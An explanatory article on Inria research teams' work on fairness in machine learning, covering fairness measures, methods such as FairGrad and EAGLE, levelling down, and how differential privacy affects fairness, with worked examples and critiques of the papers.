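# Inria research on fairness and bias in machine learning

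## The Inria teams and the notions of fairness they use

Several teams at Inria, France's national research institute for digital science and technology, work on fairness in machine learning. They study models trained on past examples to classify new cases, such as loan applicants, job candidates or patients. Such a model can make more mistakes for women than for men, or reject one ethnic group more often than another, even though nobody programmed it to. The researchers try to define this unfairness precisely enough to measure it, then look for training methods that reduce it. Much of their work also concerns privacy, because the characteristics needed to check a model for unfairness are often ones people prefer to keep private.

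### The teams and their funding

Inria spent 312.8 million euros in 2024, and a state subsidy made up 63% of its income, according to its *Rapport annuel 2024* (2025). It organises its research in project teams. Inria (2019) described these as groups of 15 to 30 people under one scientific leader, with a new road map every four years, and said it ran about 80% of them jointly with universities and other research bodies. Inria research is therefore usually shared with other institutions. For example, *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification* (Mangold, Perrot and colleagues, 2023) lists one shared affiliation covering the University of Lille, Inria, the national research centre CNRS and the engineering school Centrale Lille.

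All four of those researchers (Paul Mangold, Michaël Perrot, Aurélien Bellet and Marc Tommasi) were then in Lille, where MAGNET is based. Tommasi, a professor at the university, leads this team, which Inria shares with the computer science laboratory CRIStAL. It mainly studies privacy, fairness and ways to use less data, and according to CRIStAL it mostly looks for properties of algorithms that it can prove. Bellet has since moved to PreMeDICaL in Montpellier, though he remains an associate member of MAGNET. The statistician Julie Josse created PreMeDICaL in 2022 as a joint team of Inria and Inserm, the national institute for medical research. The team develops methods for personalised medicine that keep patients' data confidential.

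Catuscia Palamidessi leads COMETE, which works on the campus of the École polytechnique in Palaiseau, south of Paris. The team used to design formal languages for distributed systems. The first journal articles on machine learning fairness in IP Paris' *Group Comète* date from 2021 and are by Karima Makhlouf, Sami Zhioua and Palamidessi. By then Palamidessi had spent years studying how much a system's outputs reveal about its secrets, which may explain why the team came to fairness through privacy.

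FairPlay differs from the other teams because one of its partners, Criteo, is an online advertising company. Criteo founded the team in 2022 with Inria and the statistics school ENSAE. Patrick Loiseau of Inria leads it with Vianney Perchet, who works for both ENSAE and Criteo. Perchet, Molina and colleagues give its size as about ten permanent and twenty junior members in *Trading-off Privacy for Fair Allocation* (2025). When the team started, Loiseau told ENSAE Paris that the many programs learning at the same time in advertising can together discriminate without anyone intending it, for instance in who sees which job offers. Criteo has an obvious stake in how people judge automated advertising, though this doesn't make the team's mathematics wrong.

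Three projects fund or organise much of the work. Perrot coordinates FaCTor, which studies methods for enforcing fairness and how they fit with privacy and accuracy. It is a small project. According to Perrot's *Fairness Constraints and Guarantees for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the public research funder ANR supports it with 271,719 euros over 48 months from December 2023, or about 68,000 euros a year. FedMalin, which Inria launched with the postal group La Poste, is an Inria "challenge", a programme that brings several teams together. Its subject is training models across many data holders, and fairness is a minor part of it. Of the roughly fifty entries in Inria's *Publications* for FedMalin, three have fairness or equal opportunity in the title. Bellet and Tommasi both also publish under REDEEM, which covers related topics. REDEEM's *Resilient, Decentralized, and Privacy-Preserving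 Machine Learning* lists better algorithms, resistance to attacks and tests under realistic conditions as objectives, but not fairness.

### Four measures of group fairness

Most of the Lille work concerns group fairness, which requires some statistic of a model's decisions to be equal across groups defined by a sensitive attribute, such as sex or ethnic origin. Mangold and colleagues use four versions of this requirement, and an invented example shows how they differ.

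Suppose a bank receives 100 loan applications from each of two groups, A and B. In group A, 60 applicants would repay and 40 would default. In group B, 40 would repay and 60 would default. The bank uses a model to decide which applications to approve. In group A, it approves 54 of the 60 who would repay and 10 of the 40 who would default. In group B, it approves 36 of the 40 who would repay and 12 of the 60 who would default. A decision is right if the bank approves someone who would repay or refuses someone who would default.

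| Measure | What has to be equal | Group A | Group B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of all applicants who get a loan | 64% | 48% | Fails |
| Equal opportunity | Share of good payers who get a loan | 90% | 90% | Passes |
| Equalised odds | Share of right decisions, for good payers and for defaulters separately | 90% and 75% | 90% and 80% | Fails |
| Accuracy parity | Share of right decisions overall | 84% | 84% | Passes |

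The model's decisions pass two of the measures and fail the other two. Accuracy parity is perhaps the easiest to misread. The bank makes 16 mistakes in each group, but it wrongly refuses 6 people in group A and only 4 in group B. Accuracy parity counts both kinds of mistake equally, although a wrong refusal affects an applicant very differently from a wrong approval.

Nobody expects exact equality in practice, so researchers report the size of the gap. Mangold and colleagues compare each group with the whole population and average the absolute gaps. The bank approves 56% of all 200 applicants, so for demographic parity group A is 8 points above the overall rate and group B 8 points below, an average gap of 8 points. Equalised odds uses four subgroups because it separates good payers from defaulters within each group. There is no gap among good payers. Among defaulters the bank is right 78%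 of the time overall, 3 points more than in group A and 2 points less than in group B, so the average gap over the four subgroups is 1.25 points. The model is more than six times as unfair by demographic parity as by equalised odds, so an unfairness figure is hard to interpret without knowing which measure produced it.

By the paper's convention, a negative gap marks a disadvantaged group. The defaulters of group A would therefore count as disadvantaged, even though they got loans slightly more often than the defaulters of group B.

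All four measures have the same form: a constant plus a weighted sum of the model's accuracies in different subgroups. This is fairly clear from the definitions of equal opportunity, equalised odds and accuracy parity. Demographic parity takes one more small step, which works when there are only two possible decisions. Group A's approval rate is the share of right decisions among good payers times their number, plus the share of wrong decisions among defaulters times their number: 0.90 × 60 + 0.25 × 40 = 64. Because the measures share this form, a theorem about accuracy within a subgroup carries over to all four.

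### Why the measures conflict

Even a perfect model fails demographic parity if the groups differ in their true outcomes. For the bank, a perfect model would approve exactly the 60 good payers in group A and the 40 in group B. It would pass equal opportunity, equalised odds and accuracy parity, but fail demographic parity by 20 points, more than the flawed model did. To equalise the approval rates, the bank would have to approve some people it knows will default or refuse some it knows will repay. Refusing 20 good payers in group A would equalise the rates without helping anyone in group B, an outcome known as levelling down.

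The conflict does not depend on these particular numbers. Write *t* for the share of good payers who get a loan, *f* for the share of defaulters who get one, and *r* for the share of good payers in a group. The group's approval rate is then *t* × *r* + *f* × (1 − *r*). Equalised odds requires *t* and *f* to be the same in both groups, so the difference between the approval rates is

(*t* − *f*) × (*r* of group A − *r* of group B).

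This is zero only if the groups repay equally often or if *t* equals *f*, in which case the model approves defaulters as readily as good payers and is useless. Perchet and colleagues give an extreme case in which all women repay their loans and only half of the men do. Demographic parity would then require approving half of the women or all of the men, unless the lender accepts mistakes in both groups.

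They also discuss sufficiency, which requires that people who get the same prediction repay equally often, whatever their group. The bank's model fails this requirement because 84% of approved applicants in group A repay, compared with 75% in group B. When repayment rates differ between groups, sufficiency also conflicts with demographic parity and, except in special cases such as a perfect model, with equalised odds.

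The choice between measures therefore seems to depend on why the true outcomes differ, which the formulas don't show. If group B repays less often because lenders have always charged it higher interest, equal opportunity takes the resulting difference in repayment as given. Demographic parity does not, but it can mean giving loans to people who cannot repay them. None of the four measures is by itself a legal test of discrimination.

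Individual fairness requires a model to treat similar people alike, with no averaging over groups. If the bank reached demographic parity by drawing lots among the applicants of group B, two of them with the same income and debts could get opposite answers. Conversely, a bank may treat every pair of similar applicants alike and still approve far more people in one group, because the groups differ in income. The weakness of individual fairness is that somebody has to define "similar", for example by deciding whether a career break should make two applicants different. Much of the disagreement about fairness recurs in that decision.

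Some methods for fair learning do produce randomised decisions, as the lottery does. Mangold and colleagues point out that such decisions may be unusable where people expect a deterministic answer. FaCTor's main objective is to determine how fairness changes when random predictions are turned into fixed decisions, a step that Perrot describes as poorly understood in theory.

### Differential privacy

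To compute any of the group measures, someone must know which applicants belong to which group. Differential privacy is a way to learn from such records while limiting what the result gives away about any one person. Let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ in a single record, and let *T* be a training procedure that includes some randomness. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set *H* of models that it might produce,

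P[*T*(*D*) ∈ *H*] ≤ e^ε × P[*T*(*D′*) ∈ *H*] + δ.

This means that changing one person's record can hardly change the probability of any outcome. The number ε, called the privacy budget, limits that change, and a smaller ε gives more privacy. With ε = 0.1, no outcome becomes more than about 1.11 times as likely, and with ε = 1 the factor is about 2.72. At ε = 0 the result could not depend on the data at all, so training would be pointless. The term δ is a small allowance for cases in which this bound fails. In their experiments, Mangold and colleagues set δ to 1 divided by the square of the number of records.

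An attacker may start out thinking that two versions of someone's record are equally likely. If δ is zero, seeing the trained model can raise the attacker's confidence in the right version from 50% to at most 73% when ε = 1, and to at most about 52% when ε = 0.1.

The usual way to get the guarantee is to add random noise in proportion to the procedure's sensitivity, meaning how far its result could move if one record changed. Halving ε doubles the typical size of the noise, so stronger privacy reduces accuracy. The guarantee holds whatever people later do with the model, as long as they do not go back to the data. The noise can be added during training, when a trusted party holds the raw records, or earlier, as in local differential privacy, where people randomise their own data before sending them to anyone.

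### Federated and decentralised learning

Sometimes no trusted party can hold all the records. Hospitals, for example, may be unable to pool their patients' files. In federated learning several data holders, called clients, train one model together while the data stay where they are. The standard method is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which researchers at Google introduced in 2016. One round goes as follows:

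1. A central server sends the current model to the clients, or to a sample of them.
2. Each client trains its copy for a while on its own data.
3. Each client sends the updated model back, without the data.
4. The server averages the updated models, weighting each client by its number of records, and the average becomes the starting point of the next round.

The weighting in the last step affects fairness. Suppose one hospital has 9,000 patients and another has 1,000. If training moves some parameter of the model to 0.2 at the large hospital and to 1.2 at the small one, the server computes 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.3, which is close to what suits the large hospital. This does little harm if the two hospitals have similar patients, but otherwise the small hospital may get a model that works badly for it. The four group measures can miss this unfairness between clients, because a model might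 be equally accurate for men and women at every hospital and still be poor at one of them.

MAGNET and REDEEM both study fully decentralised learning, which does without the server that every client must accept in FedAvg. Each participant trains a model on its own data, exchanges models with a few neighbours in a network, and averages the models it receives with its own, so information spreads step by step. No single organisation runs the process or sees every update.

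Keeping the data local is not enough to keep them private in either arrangement, because the updates depend on the data and can reveal them. Inria lists among FedMalin's publications a 2025 paper by Francesco Diana and colleagues on reconstructing clients' data in federated learning, and a 2024 paper by Abdellah El Mrini, Edwige Cyffers and Bellet on privacy attacks in decentralised learning. Cyffers and Bellet have also worked on differentially private methods to protect the data in both arrangements.

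## Reducing unfairness without making people worse off

After choosing a measure of fairness, developers still need a way to train a model that meets it. Many early methods for training fair models handled only yes-or-no decisions or only two groups, or needed a special training procedure. Maheshwari and Perrot (2022) designed *FairGrad* so that developers could add it to ordinary training by changing a few lines of code. The method works for all four group measures, but its results also raise the question of who is made worse off to achieve equality.

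### How FairGrad works

FairGrad relies on the form that the four measures share. Write *e*ⱼ for the model's error rate in group *j*. For each group *k*, the measure gives a number

*F*ₖ = *c*ₖ + Σⱼ *c*ₖⱼ × *e*ⱼ,

which, as before, is negative for a disadvantaged group. The constants *c* depend on the measure and the data but not on the model. For accuracy parity, *F*ₖ is simply the overall error rate minus the group's own. Equalised odds again uses the four subgroups.

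A model is fair when every *F*ₖ is zero. To get there, FairGrad keeps a running total *m*ₖ for each group and uses the totals to decide how much each group counts in training. The weight of group *j* is

*w*ⱼ = *p*ⱼ + Σₖ *c*ₖⱼ × *m*ₖ,

where *p*ⱼ is the group's share of the data. Training proceeds in small batches of examples, and each batch goes as follows:

1. The model predicts the labels of the examples.
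2. FairGrad computes *F*ₖ for each group from these predictions and adds 0.01 × *F*ₖ to the total *m*ₖ.
3. It recomputes the weights, which fall for favoured groups and rise for disadvantaged ones.
4. It multiplies each group's loss (a number that grows as the predictions get further from the true labels) by the group's weight, and adjusts the model to reduce the sum.

Suppose that groups A and B are equally large and that the model errs on 10% of A and 20% of B. For accuracy parity, *F* is then 0.05 for A and −0.05 for B, and one update moves the weights from 0.5 each to 0.4995 for A and 0.5005 for B. If the gap stayed the same, A's weight would reach zero after 1,000 updates. Further updates would make it negative, and training would then push the model toward more errors on A.

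FairGrad adds little computation. When Maheshwari and Perrot trained a 110-million-parameter language model on tweets, it lengthened each pass through the data by about 2%. However, they don't prove that training will reach a fair model, or even that one exists for a given dataset.

One of their tests used Adult, a standard dataset of 45,222 people, with sex as the sensitive attribute. The task is to predict whether someone earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. A simple linear model gave these results, averaged over five runs:

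| Measure | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, FairGrad | Average gap, ordinary training | Average gap, FairGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy parity | 84.6% | 81.2% | 5.7 points | 1.0 point |
| Equalised odds | 84.6% | 82.8% | 4.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Equal opportunity | 84.6% | 83.5% | 2.6 points | 0.5 points |

FairGrad removed most of the unfairness in each case. The 3.3 points of accuracy lost for accuracy parity were about a third of the ordinary model's gain over a model that always predicts the lower income, which is right about 75% of the time. Part of the loss arose because Maheshwari and Perrot chose as the final model the least unfair candidate whose accuracy on validation data was within 3 points of the best.

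### Levelling down

The averages don't show which group became worse off, but each group's error rate can be calculated using the published gaps. Under ordinary training, the model errs on about 7.7% of the better-served group and 19.2% of the other. Under FairGrad with accuracy parity, the rates are about 17.5% and 19.4%. FairGrad narrowed the gap by more than doubling the error rate in the better-served group, without reducing it in the other. The better-served group makes up about a third of the records, so it is probably the women.

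Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, object to this kind of result. In their view, levelling down persists because it is mathematically convenient, and no social, legal or ethical reason supports it. They want methods that level up by helping the disadvantaged group without arbitrarily harming anyone else. They concede that this is harder, may require new data, and isn't always possible when a system is already well designed. When it isn't possible, a developer has to choose between leaving the gap and levelling down. The objection also seems weaker when the decisions share out something scarce, since a job that one group loses can go to the other. But on the Adult dataset, the extra errors don't seem to have helped anyone.

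FairGrad allows negative weights on groups, while several earlier methods allowed only positive ones. Maheshwari and Perrot prove that positive weights are sometimes not enough for accuracy parity. Suppose the best model with equal error rates errs on 15% of each group, while an unfair model errs on 5% of group A and 12% of group B. If the weights are positive and add up to one, the unfair model's weighted error is at most 12%, so training will always favor it. Only a negative weight on A can change that, but the unfair model is better for both groups. The condition in the proof is that such a model exists, so wherever it holds, exact accuracy parity leaves every group worse off than it could be.

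As a first remedy, Maheshwari and Perrot offer a version of FairGrad that tolerates gaps up to a chosen size. This reduces the need for levelling down but does not rule it out.

### People who belong to several groups

A model can treat the sexes equally and ethnic groups equally, yet still treat some combinations of sex and ethnicity worse than others. Suppose it is right for 90% of men and 70% of women of one ethnic origin, and for 70% of men and 90% of women of another. If the four groups are the same size, it is right 80% of the time for each sex and each origin, but its accuracy differs by up to 20 points between the four groups. Intersectional fairness means fairness across such combinations.

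The most common measure of fairness across combined groups, differential fairness, is the logarithm of the ratio between a model's performance in the best-off group and in the worst-off group, so zero means perfect equality. *Fair Without Leveling Down* (Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues, 2023) shows a weakness of this measure by comparing two models. The first gives a favourable decision to 50% of deserving people in its worst-off group and 60% in its best-off group. The second reaches 65% and 95%. Differential fairness is 0.18 for the first model and 0.38 for the second, so the first counts as fairer although both groups do better under the second. Overall accuracy may not show that these groups are doing worse either, because with many combined groups most people are in neither the best-off nor the worst-off one.

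Their alternative, α-intersectional fairness, also takes account of how badly the worst-off group does:

α × (1 − worst) + (1 − α) × (1 − best) / (1 − worst).

Here "worst" and "best" are the model's performance, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the groups where it performs worst and best. A lower score is meant to indicate a fairer model. The score depends only on the worst-off group when α = 1, and only on the comparison between the two groups when α = 0. Maheshwari and colleagues recommend setting α to 0.75 when mistakes harm some groups more than others, 0.25 when the law requires similar outcomes, and 0.5 otherwise.

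The idea is sensible, but the second term is backwards as printed. It is highest when the groups do equally well and falls as the gap widens. A worked example in the paper matches one minus this ratio, which would be correct, but the results tables match the ratio as printed. The error rates in the best-off and worst-off groups are therefore better evidence than the scores.

The main experiment compares ordinary training with four fairness methods on two image and text datasets and two sets of psychological questionnaires answered in free text.

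The clearest case comes from CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of faces. The model has to tell whether a person is smiling, and four yes-or-no attributes, including sex and youth, divide the people into 16 groups. With ordinary training, the model wrongly labels 8% of unsmiling faces as smiling in the best-off group and 36% in the worst-off group. With FairGrad the figures are 14% and 39%, so both groups do worse. Differential fairness still improves slightly, from 0.36 to 0.34, a change within the error range.

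FairGrad looks less fair than ordinary training here under the published α-intersectional score, but only because of the reversed term. With that term corrected, FairGrad would again look fairer unless α were above about 0.82, which is higher than any value Maheshwari and colleagues recommend.

Levelling down can be avoided. On the same photographs, a method that trains the model to hide the sensitive attributes from a second network lowered the two error rates to 7% and 32%. Another method raised the share of hateful tweets that the model detected from 77% to 84% in the worst-off group and from 96% to 98% in the best-off group. Maheshwari and colleagues conclude that every method levels down on some dataset and measure, but their test is strict, because a method fails if either the worst-off or the best-off group does worse than under ordinary training, even by one point and even if the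 other group gains.

More worryingly, the best method on CelebA beat ordinary training in the worst-off group by 26 points with one attribute but by only 3 points with four, probably because each combined group has fewer examples to learn from. A follow-up, *Synthetic Data Generation for Intersectional Fairness by Leveraging Hierarchical Group Structure* (2024), proposes generating artificial examples by using the fact that small groups are subsets of larger ones.

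### Fairness between clients

Equality can also harm clients in federated learning, where a common aim is loss parity, meaning that the shared model has the same loss on every client's data. Suppose one hospital has clear scans and could reach a loss as low as 0.1 by training on its own data, while another has blurred scans and cannot get below 0.5 with any model. Loss parity then requires a loss of at least 0.5 for both. The first hospital gets a much worse model than it could have trained alone, and the second gains nothing.

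Erraji, Perrot and Bellet (2026), in *Loss Gap Parity for Fairness in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, compare each client with itself instead. A client's loss gap is its loss under the shared model minus the lowest loss it could reach by training on its own data. Loss gap parity requires equal gaps across clients, which would allow losses of 0.2 and 0.6 in the example. Erraji and colleagues credit a 2023 method, FOCUS, with proposing the idea. Loss gap parity takes each client's data as given, so if the second hospital's scans are blurred because it cannot afford better equipment, it allows the resulting difference in loss.

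Their algorithm, EAGLE, adds a penalty for unequal gaps to the usual objective of a low average loss. A number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The rounds are those of FedAvg, except that each client also reports its gap, and the server uses the gaps to give each of the *K* clients a weight for the next round:

weight of client *k* = 1 + 4λ / (*K* − 1) × Σ (gap of *k* − gap of each other client).

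The client then multiplies its training steps by this weight. With two clients, λ = 1 and gaps of 0.5 and 0.1, the weights are 1 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.6 and 1 − 4 × 0.4 = −0.6. EAGLE rescales them so that their squares add up to one, which gives about 0.97 and −0.22. The negative weight reverses the second client's training steps, so its update worsens the shared model for a client that the model already serves well. EAGLE can therefore level down too if λ is large.

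Erraji and colleagues tested this on EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten letters and digits, which they split very unevenly among ten clients. They used a linear model and a larger neural network. On DirtyMNIST, five clients held different shares of ambiguous digits, from none to all. In the results below, a negative gap means the shared model did better on held-out data than the client's own model.

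| Test | Method | Worst client's gap | Best client's gap | Variance of gaps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST, linear | FedAvg | 0.106 | −0.459 | 0.033 | 0.692 |
| EMNIST, linear | EAGLE, λ = 1 | 0.073 | −0.381 | 0.020 | 0.687 |
| EMNIST, network | FedAvg | 0.294 | −0.512 | 0.047 | 0.844 |
| EMNIST, network | EAGLE, λ = 1 | 0.063 | −0.348 | 0.013 | 0.844 |
| DirtyMNIST | FedAvg | −0.083 | −0.877 | 0.081 | 0.889 |
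| DirtyMNIST | EAGLE, λ = 0.3 | −0.099 | −0.896 | 0.086 | 0.897 |
| DirtyMNIST | EAGLE, λ = 0.7 | −0.076 | −0.787 | 0.067 | 0.878 |

On EMNIST, the worst-served client gains and the best-served client loses some of its advantage, while accuracy falls little or not at all. The result is more convincing for the larger network than for the linear model, where the worst client's improvement is small compared with the error ranges (±0.170 for FedAvg and ±0.123 for EAGLE over four repetitions).

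The results on DirtyMNIST are less favourable. No λ that Erraji and colleagues tried both lowers the variance below FedAvg's and improves the worst client's gap, although λ = 0.5 comes close, with a variance of 0.082 and a worst gap of −0.094. At λ = 3 the variance falls to 0.005, but even the best client's gap is 0.140, which means that every client would have done better training alone.

Erraji and colleagues acknowledge that λ therefore needs careful tuning. EAGLE also needs a reliable estimate of each client's best local loss, which is hard to get for clients with little data. Every client must also stay available throughout training, which may be feasible for a group of hospitals but not for thousands of phones.

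### Whether fairness must cost accuracy

A fairness constraint can never raise accuracy above that of the best unconstrained rule, and sometimes it leaves a model no more accurate than making the same decision for everyone. Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2021), in *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints*, prove this for equal opportunity when the available information leaves the true outcome uncertain. One of their examples, retold with loans, has four kinds of applicant. In group A, one kind repays 45% of the time and a smaller kind 75%. In group B, the two kinds repay 75% and 80% of the time. The most accurate rule refuses only the first kind and is right 68.75% of the time. But this refuses many people in A who would repay, and refusing the same share of such people in B, as equal opportunity requires, would lose more accuracy than the refusals in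 A gained. No rule that satisfies equal opportunity beats approving everyone, which is right 65% of the time. The conflict disappears if each group contains some people whom the bank should approve and some whom it should refuse, so it may be fairly rare in practice.

Decision-makers do not always use the most accurate rule, and when they don't, a fairness constraint can improve their selections. Emelianov, Loiseau and colleagues (2020), in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, study selection when candidates' scores are noisier in one group than in the other. Suppose two equally large groups have the same distribution of ability. A test measures ability exactly in one group, but in the other it adds noise whose variance is three times that of ability. An employer who takes the top 10% of all scores picks mostly from the noisy group, where many high scores are due to luck,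 and the people selected are on average 0.96 standard deviations above the mean in ability. If the employer instead takes the top 10% of each group, which satisfies demographic parity, the average rises to 1.32. An employer who properly discounted the noisy scores would reach about 1.43, and requiring demographic parity would then lower the average.

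## Whether protecting privacy makes models less fair

Differential privacy prevents a model from depending much on any one person's record. This may reduce accuracy most for small groups, because the model has few other records to learn from. Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, found this effect in neural networks that classified images and text. One network that labelled faces as male or female was much less accurate for black faces than for white ones, and the gap was wider with differential privacy than without it.

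The networks were trained with DP-SGD, a common method for protecting privacy. In ordinary training, each example pulls the model's parameters in the direction that would reduce the model's error on it. DP-SGD shortens any pull above a set length, adds up the pulls and adds random noise to the sum. Suppose the limit is 1, and a typical example pulls with a length of 1 if it comes from a large group and 5 if it comes from a small group that the model fits badly. The small group then loses 80% of its influence, while the large group loses none. The noise also affects the small group more, because it has fewer pulls to outweigh the noise.

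### A limit on the change in fairness

Experiments like this showed that protecting privacy can increase unfairness, but not when to expect an increase or how large it can be. Mangold and colleagues proved an upper limit on the increase for a simpler class of models.

The proof by Mangold and colleagues starts from the confidence margin, which is the model's score for the true label minus its highest score for any other label. The margin is positive when the model is right and negative when it is wrong. They assume that a person's margin differs between two models by at most *L* times the distance between the models' parameters, where *L* can vary from person to person. The two models are therefore both right or both wrong about anyone whose margin is larger in absolute value than *L* times that distance.

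Suppose the distance is 0.1 and *L* is 2 for everyone, so no margin moves by more than 0.2. If 95% of group A and 80% of group B have margins larger than that, the model's accuracy can change by at most 5 points in group A and 20 points in group B. Accuracy can therefore change more in a group for which the model's predictions are less confident.

In general, the change in a group's accuracy is at most

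(average of *L* / |margin| in the group) × (distance between the models).

All four measures of group fairness are weighted sums of such accuracies, so they too change at most in proportion to the distance.

It remains to find how far privacy moves a model. In output perturbation, the developer finds the best non-private model and then adds random noise to its parameters once. The noise has to hide the effect of any single record, and with *n* records this effect shrinks as 1/*n*. Each of the *p* parameters gets its own noise, so the total distance grows as √*p*. With probability at least 1 − ζ, the distance is at most

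Λ × √(32 *p* × ln(1.25/δ) × ln(2/ζ)) / (μ *n* ε).

Here Λ limits how steep the loss function is, and μ measures how sharply it curves upwards around its minimum. The possible change in fairness is roughly proportional to √*p*/*n*, so doubling the number of records *n* halves it, and quadrupling the number of parameters *p* doubles it. Mangold and colleagues prove the same rate for DP-SGD, apart from logarithmic factors.

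They calculated the limit for logistic regression, a simple linear model, with ε = 1 and sex as the sensitive attribute. With 99% probability, privacy changes the average demographic parity gap by at most 0.0975 on CelebA (182,339 training records) and 0.0026 on folktables, a collection of US census survey data (1,498,050 training records). The folktables result is strong, since a change of a quarter of a percentage point hardly matters. The CelebA result is much less reassuring, since a change of 9.75 points could more than double the bank's average gap of 8 points in the earlier example.

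Actual changes in fairness are probably much smaller than the limit. Mangold and colleagues drew 100 private models for each setting, and the models' fairness varied less than the limit allows, though it followed the same trend. With ε = 1, the limit was informative only with about 100,000 records or more.

The theorem applies only to strongly convex training problems, which have a single best model and a loss that rises at some minimum rate in every direction away from it. Logistic regression meets this condition if training also penalises large parameters, but neural networks generally don't. The part of the proof about margins holds for any two models, so it would extend to neural networks if someone could bound the distance between the models trained with and without privacy.

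The theorem also limits only the change in fairness, so if the non-private model is very unfair, the private one may be just as unfair. *Fairness Meets Privacy* (Say, Denis and Pinot, 2025) criticises the result for this reason and proposes a method that enforces demographic parity and differential privacy together. The method first trains a private classifier, then adjusts each group's scores, again with added noise, until the groups receive each decision at similar rates. The adjustment needs no true labels, because demographic parity doesn't depend on them. With *N* unlabelled records, the remaining error in demographic parity shrinks as log(*N*)/√*N*, almost as fast as in the best methods without privacy.

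### Why the results do not contradict each other

Bagdasaryan and colleagues studied neural networks, which the theorem doesn't cover and which have far more parameters. Even if it did cover them, having 10 million parameters instead of CelebA's 38 would make the limit about 500 times larger, all else being equal, which is too large to rule anything out. The limit also varies by group and is loose for a group in which many people have small margins, so the theorem doesn't rule out the harm that Bagdasaryan and colleagues observed.

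The harm may depend partly on how developers design the network. *An Empirical Analysis of Fairness Notions under Differential Privacy* (Santana de Oliveira, Kaplan and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of adding privacy. The study came from the software company SAP, and one of its researchers was also at Inria. The first way applies DP-SGD to the network that worked best without privacy, as most earlier studies had done. The second searches for the network that works best with DP-SGD. The table shows the gaps, in percentage points, between the best-off and worst-off groups, each a combination of sex and race.

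| Task and measure | No privacy | Privacy added to the same network | Network chosen for private training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, demographic parity | 44 | 53 | 32 |
| Employment, equalised odds | 59 | 66 | 29 |
| Income, demographic parity | 42 | 61 | 26 |
| Income, equalised odds | 44 | 85 | 38 |

Adding privacy to the existing network widened every gap, but choosing a suitable network made every gap smaller than it was originally. However, the search for a network also uses up some of the privacy budget. Santana de Oliveira and colleagues put the total budget at about 27, which formally allows an outcome to become some 500 billion times as likely when one record changes. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how strong privacy protection affects these gaps.

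Groups can also differ in the size of their feature values. In a linear model, *L* is twice the length of a person's feature vector, so noise changes scores most for people with large feature values. *Differentially Empirical Risk Minimization under the Fairness Lens* (2021) proves that, because of this difference, output perturbation can raise the loss more in one group than in another, even in simple linear models. Emelianov and Perrot (2024) similarly find, in *On the Impact of Output Perturbation on Fairness in Binary Linear Classification*, that the effect of the noise on group fairness depends on people's margins divided by the length of their feature vectors.

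Emelianov and Perrot also study individual fairness. Output perturbation can again do only limited damage, but the limit grows with the number of parameters. This is probably because the guarantee must cover every pair of similar people, and each extra parameter gives the noise another direction in which to push their scores apart.

### Randomising the sensitive attribute

The work described so far assumes a trusted party that holds the raw records, whereas COMETE mostly studies local differential privacy. The simplest local method is randomised response. For an attribute with two values, each person sends the true value with probability

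e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

and the other value otherwise. With ε = 1, people send the truth with probability 0.73.

Suppose 700 people belong to group A and 300 to group B. About 408 will report B, but only 219 of them belong to it. The collector can still work out that B makes up about 30% of people, because the error rate is known. But each reported group includes members of the other, so a model trained on the reports is less able to treat the two groups differently.

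In *(Local) Differential Privacy has NO Disparate Impact on Fairness* (2023), Arcolezi, Makhlouf and Palamidessi tested seven local differential privacy methods on three datasets. They randomised four sensitive attributes in the training data, trained a model on the result and tested it on original data. Fairness generally improved slightly. On the Adult dataset, women received the favourable prediction 0.44 times as often as men without privacy, and about 0.48 times as often with ε = 0.25. The demographic parity gap fell from 37 to 34 points, and the model lost only about 1% of its accuracy.

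The title is too strong even for these results. On ACSCoverage, where the model predicts who has public health insurance, the difference in accuracy between people with and without a disability grew from 17 to 30 points. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had also measured accuracy.

Arcolezi and colleagues protected only four attributes and left the labels and all other features unchanged. DP-SGD protects each person's whole record and has to disturb everything the model learns, so the two studies don't test the same claim.

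The way people divided their privacy budget probably explains part of the improvement. Someone who answers four questions has to split the budget, ε, between them. Arcolezi and colleagues propose splitting it in proportion to each attribute's number of possible values. On Adult, age has 74 values, native country 41, race 5 and sex 2, so sex gets 2/122 of the budget. With ε = 1, randomised response then sends the true sex with probability 0.504, almost a coin toss. Even with ε = 50, the highest value tested, it sends the true sex only 69% of the time. Fairness on Adult stayed slightly better at every ε under this split, as expected if the training data contained little information about sex. The improvement may be small because features such as occupation still reveal some of that information.

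Makhlouf, Arcolezi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Impact of Multi-dimensional Local Differential Privacy on Fairness*, found that randomising several sensitive attributes generally reduces the gaps between the two groups more than randomising one does. It typically affects only one of the groups, and which one depends on how common the favourable outcome is.

### When randomised response helps

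In *A Systematic and Formal Study of the Impact of Local Differential Privacy* (2024), Makhlouf, Arcolezi, Palamidessi and Tamara Stefanović derived conditions under which randomised response makes a model fairer. They assume that, for each group and combination of other features, the model gives the favourable decision if favourable outcomes are at least as common as unfavourable ones in its training data.

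Take applicants with the same income. In group A, 60 repaid and 20 defaulted, a surplus of 40. In group B, 10 repaid and 30 defaulted, a surplus of −20. Without privacy, the model approves A and refuses B. Randomised response replaces each group's surplus with a mixture of the two:

new surplus = *q* × own surplus + (1 − *q*) × other group's surplus,

where *q* is the probability of sending the truth. With ε = 1, group B's surplus is about −4, and the model still refuses it. With ε = 0.5, it is about +3, and the model approves both groups.

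If the surpluses were 20 and −40 instead, the same noise would make the model refuse both groups, which is levelling down. Both outcomes occur in the real data. On Adult, the share of women who received the favourable prediction rose from 91% to 93%, while the share of men stayed the same. On COMPAS, a dataset of defendants in Florida with scores for their risk of reoffending, the demographic parity gap between black and other defendants fell from 21 to 15 points, but only because the other defendants received fewer low-risk predictions.

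Among people whose other features are the same, the noise can remove a gap between groups but never reverse it. Makhlouf and Arcolezi extend this result to overall demographic parity if the other features are unrelated to the sensitive attribute and the same group is disadvantaged throughout. For equal opportunity, they require instead that people with the same features have the same chance of a favourable true outcome in both groups. They did not study accuracy parity, the measure that worsened on ACSCoverage.

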